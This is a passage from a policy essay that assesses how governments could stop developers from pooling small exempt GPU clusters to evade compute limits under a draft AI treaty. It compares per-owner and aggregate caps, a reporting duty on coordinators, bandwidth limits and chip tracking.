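But no company can see what its customers rent elsewhere. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, conclude that cloud companies could probably detect workloads that a developer has split to avoid regulation. Kryś and colleagues were less optimistic in 2025, writing that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly and that detection would be hard unless providers shared information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the capacity that each cloud customer receives, which they rate as moderately effective but relatively invasive.

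Sellers, cloud companies and the agency that checks their records would do most of the work. In the United States, that agency would probably be the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is already short of money and up-to-date technology. The government requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald say even this would not fully close the gap. They would like accredited private auditors to help, though no accreditation system exists yet.

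Some ordinary organisations would also exceed the cap. A university where ten departments each have 12 H100s holds 120, even if the departments never work together. It could keep using them in a declared facility, but that would be a real burden for a modest amount of hardware.

To cover the volunteers, the cap would have to fall below 0.3 H100-equivalents. A cap that low would also cover everyone else with a good gaming card.

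### A cap on a country's exempt chips

An aggregate cap ignores who owns the chips. If the regulator wants to be sure that exempt hardware can't complete a certain run, the calculation is

cap = capacity needed in one cluster × efficiency penalty ÷ share of exempt chips that join

With a sixfold penalty, the caps in H100-equivalents would be:

| Run to prevent | Capacity needed in one cluster | Cap if all exempt chips join | Cap if a tenth join |
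|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 39,000 | 234,000 | 2.3 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days | 3,900 | 23,400 | 234,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, on the treaty's assumptions | 16 | 96 | 960 |

The last row is too generous because a few clusters would lose much less than a factor of six. Even so, a cap of 960 would allow only 60 full exempt clusters.

The better consumer cards and small clusters may already add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, although that total rests on guesses. If it is right, only the cap of 2.3 million is high enough to cover existing hardware. The world would exceed the lower caps on the first day, and governments would have to take hardware away from people who had done nothing wrong. A cap high enough to avoid this would not stop someone from pooling 368 H100s.

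Since pools can cross borders, countries would also have to agree on one total and divide it among themselves.

The draft treaty has no cap on exempt chips. The closest provision is Article VI, which lets the governing council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. This is meant to stop countries from stockpiling chips they could use after leaving the treaty. A production limit is easier to enforce than a limit on chips in use because only a few factories make advanced chips. But it would slow the growth of exempt hardware only if it covered gaming cards, and it would not affect cards people already own.

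An aggregate cap needs a registry, or at least good sales records. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training allows many data centres to act as one. Chips could report their approximate location by answering signals from trusted servers, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from the server. Avellar and Grunewald think exporters could introduce this within about a year, using security features that chips already have. Rahman is more cautious and says many older chips lack the necessary firmware. Location reports would help find clusters, but they can't show who controls the chips or whether they are training a model together.

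A hard cap would also require rationing, because once a country reached its total, a new laboratory could buy exempt chips only if someone else gave theirs up. Using the total as a warning level seems more sensible. Governments would estimate the exempt stock every year from sales records and review the other limits if the stock grew too large. An error of 20% or 30% would not matter much for that purpose.

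### A duty on the coordinator

A rule could make whoever coordinates a pooled run responsible for its total training compute, rather than counting hardware. The coordinator can calculate that total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, without knowing who owns the chips.

The rule could require the coordinator to report a run above a certain size before it starts and to be able to stop it. In the first situation, the coordinator is the company. In the second, the duty falls on the person who controls the 23 companies, no matter whose name is on the invoices. Someone who conceals ownership is unlikely to report a run, so the regulator would still depend on whistleblowers or investigators, but they would have to prove only who directed the training, not who owned the chips.

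The duty also fits today's volunteer projects, since Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI all recruit in public and announce their results. Only a few organisers would have to report, not the owners of the graphics cards.

The draft treaty already requires advance reports for runs above 10²² FLOP, which INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B all exceeded. But its procedure is written for a single training facility, where American and Chinese inspectors must be present and approve the run in writing. Pluralis-8B had up to 60 contributors' nodes online at once, so inspectors would have had to visit dozens of homes and offices. For a pool, it would make more sense to send them to the coordinator, who could show them the code, the data and the list of participants.

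The duty would fail if a run had no coordinator. In a fully peer-to-peer network, the participants' computers would combine the updates and assign the work themselves, and new computers could join without permission. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network would have no obvious person to hold responsible and no off switch. Some developers aim to build one, but no training project has done so.

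A law could prepare for pooled training runs by placing the duty on whoever starts a run. Placing it on whoever publishes the software would be riskier, because researchers and companies use the same programs for ordinary training. Without international cooperation, the law would not reach a coordinator in another country.

### A limit on data exchange

A limit on how fast exempt devices can exchange data would work without information about who owns them. It could apply to internet connections or to the chips themselves.

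Rahman's simulator shows how slow internet connections would have to be. The table gives the cheapest set of exempt clusters that matches a 10²⁵ FLOP run in one data centre:

| Connection speed | Clusters | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $13 million |
| 300 megabits per second | 23 | $19 million |
| 100 megabits per second | 34 | $31 million |
| 10 megabits per second | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |

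Only the slowest connection makes a large difference, and it is a sixth of the typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. A government that limited connections to that speed would disrupt video calls, remote work and much else. Rahman calls the burden extreme and does not recommend such a limit.

A limit on the chips could be more selective. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection would carry the text a finished model reads and writes, but not the gradients from training.

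*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) describes a small prototype that connected two computers, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, and measured the traffic between them. Ordinary training of two language models averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Generating text with a finished model averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and generating images peaked at 700 kilobytes per second. A limit of 1 megabyte per second therefore separated training from normal use. It also caught a DiLoCo training run that exchanged updates only every 500 steps.

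The test was small, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the software isn't secure enough for real inspections. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so a working system would need an exception for that. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which needs much less communication than pretraining. They also warn that better training methods could eventually stay below the limit. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes low bandwidth needs as critical for using spare chips in places without fast connections.

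The prototype also had a different purpose, which was to let the owner of a declared data centre prove that nobody is training a model there. Nobody inspects exempt devices, so manufacturers would have to build the limit into new chips, and hundreds of millions of older devices would not have it. The limit would also have to leave a computer's other traffic alone, since a 100-gigabyte game takes 28 hours to download at 1 megabyte per second.

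### Combining the limits

A per-owner cap and a duty on the coordinator complement each other, and neither requires a register of gaming cards. The cap restricts a company or person who collects many small clusters, even if nobody can prove that the clusters work together. The duty applies to volunteer projects, whose members are all far below the cap.

The two rules would leave one important gap, which is a private pool whose members really are independent and whose coordinator doesn't report it. Finding such a pool would take other methods. Rahman rates how well several of them would work against private groups and states, and how much they would burden everyone else:

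| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for exempt clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

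These ratings are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. They mainly concern a well-funded developer who has to buy hardware and hire staff for many sites. MIRI argues that the combined measures make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. The argument is convincing for thousands of sites, but less so for the 23 in the example, which a few people could look after.

### Limits that shrink

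Caps on totals would have to shrink as algorithms improve, just as the treaty's cluster limit would. Scher and colleagues hope that restricting research would slow the threefold yearly improvement that they cite. After corresponding with them, Rahman assumes that under the treaty, software would improve by 50% a year. To give the same protection, the limits would have to fall as follows, in H100-equivalents:

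| Years | Per-owner cap, 3× a year | Per-owner cap, 1.5× a year | Aggregate cap, 3× a year | Aggregate cap, 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 234,000 | 234,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 78,000 | 156,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 7.1 | 26,000 | 104,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 4.7 | 8,700 | 69,000 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 2.1 | 960 | 31,000 |

The per-owner cap would fall below a single good graphics card after about 3.6 years at the faster rate and almost ten years at the slower rate. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would immediately cut the cap from 16 to 2.2.

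Scher and colleagues don't want governments to adopt the limits at the bottom of the table, because they doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. This is one of their main reasons for restricting AI research, including research on decentralised training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. Their hardware limits therefore depend on the research limits, which are probably harder to enforce because a new algorithm can spread as a short paper or a few hundred lines of code.

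Limits on totals could instead have an expiry date. If a per-owner cap lapsed after two years unless the government renewed it, officials would have to check regularly whether the number still made sense. The cap might also need to rise if a model turned out to be less dangerous than feared.

### Whether such limits are worth having

The policy writer Dean Ball doubts that compute thresholds can last. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after the veto of California's SB 1047, Ball argues that a developer could split a run among several facilities and stay below the threshold for customer checks at each one. Ball also points out that computing keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small companies over time unless the government raises it. The draft treaty's supporters, by contrast, want to lower their limits over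 time because algorithms keep improving. Both trends are real, so a fixed limit would burden more companies and protect less as time passes.

When Ball's article appeared, it was unclear whether a training run could combine data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B have since shown that both are possible, although at a small scale. Ball thought AI training was unlikely ever to resemble Folding@home, and no volunteer project has come close to the frontier.

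The argument is strong against rules that apply to each facility separately, but a per-owner cap is designed to count all of an owner's facilities together. Heim and Pilz told Transformer that governments could do this fairly easily for frontier training, since only about a dozen companies own enough hardware. They also suggested that cloud companies share information so that nobody could split a training run among them unnoticed. According to the article, however, reinforcement learning may make this harder.

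A short list of companies is enough to keep the problem manageable under a rule that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, but not under one as strict as the draft treaty, which sets its limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Very few organisations could assemble the 234,000 scattered H100s for a frontier-scale run, but far more could afford the $19 million for the 23 clusters in the example. In Rahman's simulator, two exempt clusters costing $1.6 million are enough to exceed the treaty's limit.

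Ball's deeper objection is that governments can't control AI development and will push it out of sight if they try. Ball would prefer them to build institutions that can cope with widely available AI. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They think large companies will stay ahead, and that export controls will still matter because low-communication methods don't reduce the total compute training needs. They also see benefits in pooling, which could weaken the concentration of power in a few companies and let hospitals or individuals help train a model without handing over their private data.

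Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by how much it adds to existing risk. If pooled models stay well behind the frontier and society can develop defences in time, governments may not need to intervene. A duty to report large pooled runs would suit this approach better than a cap, because governments could see how far pooled models trail the frontier without restricting anyone's hardware.
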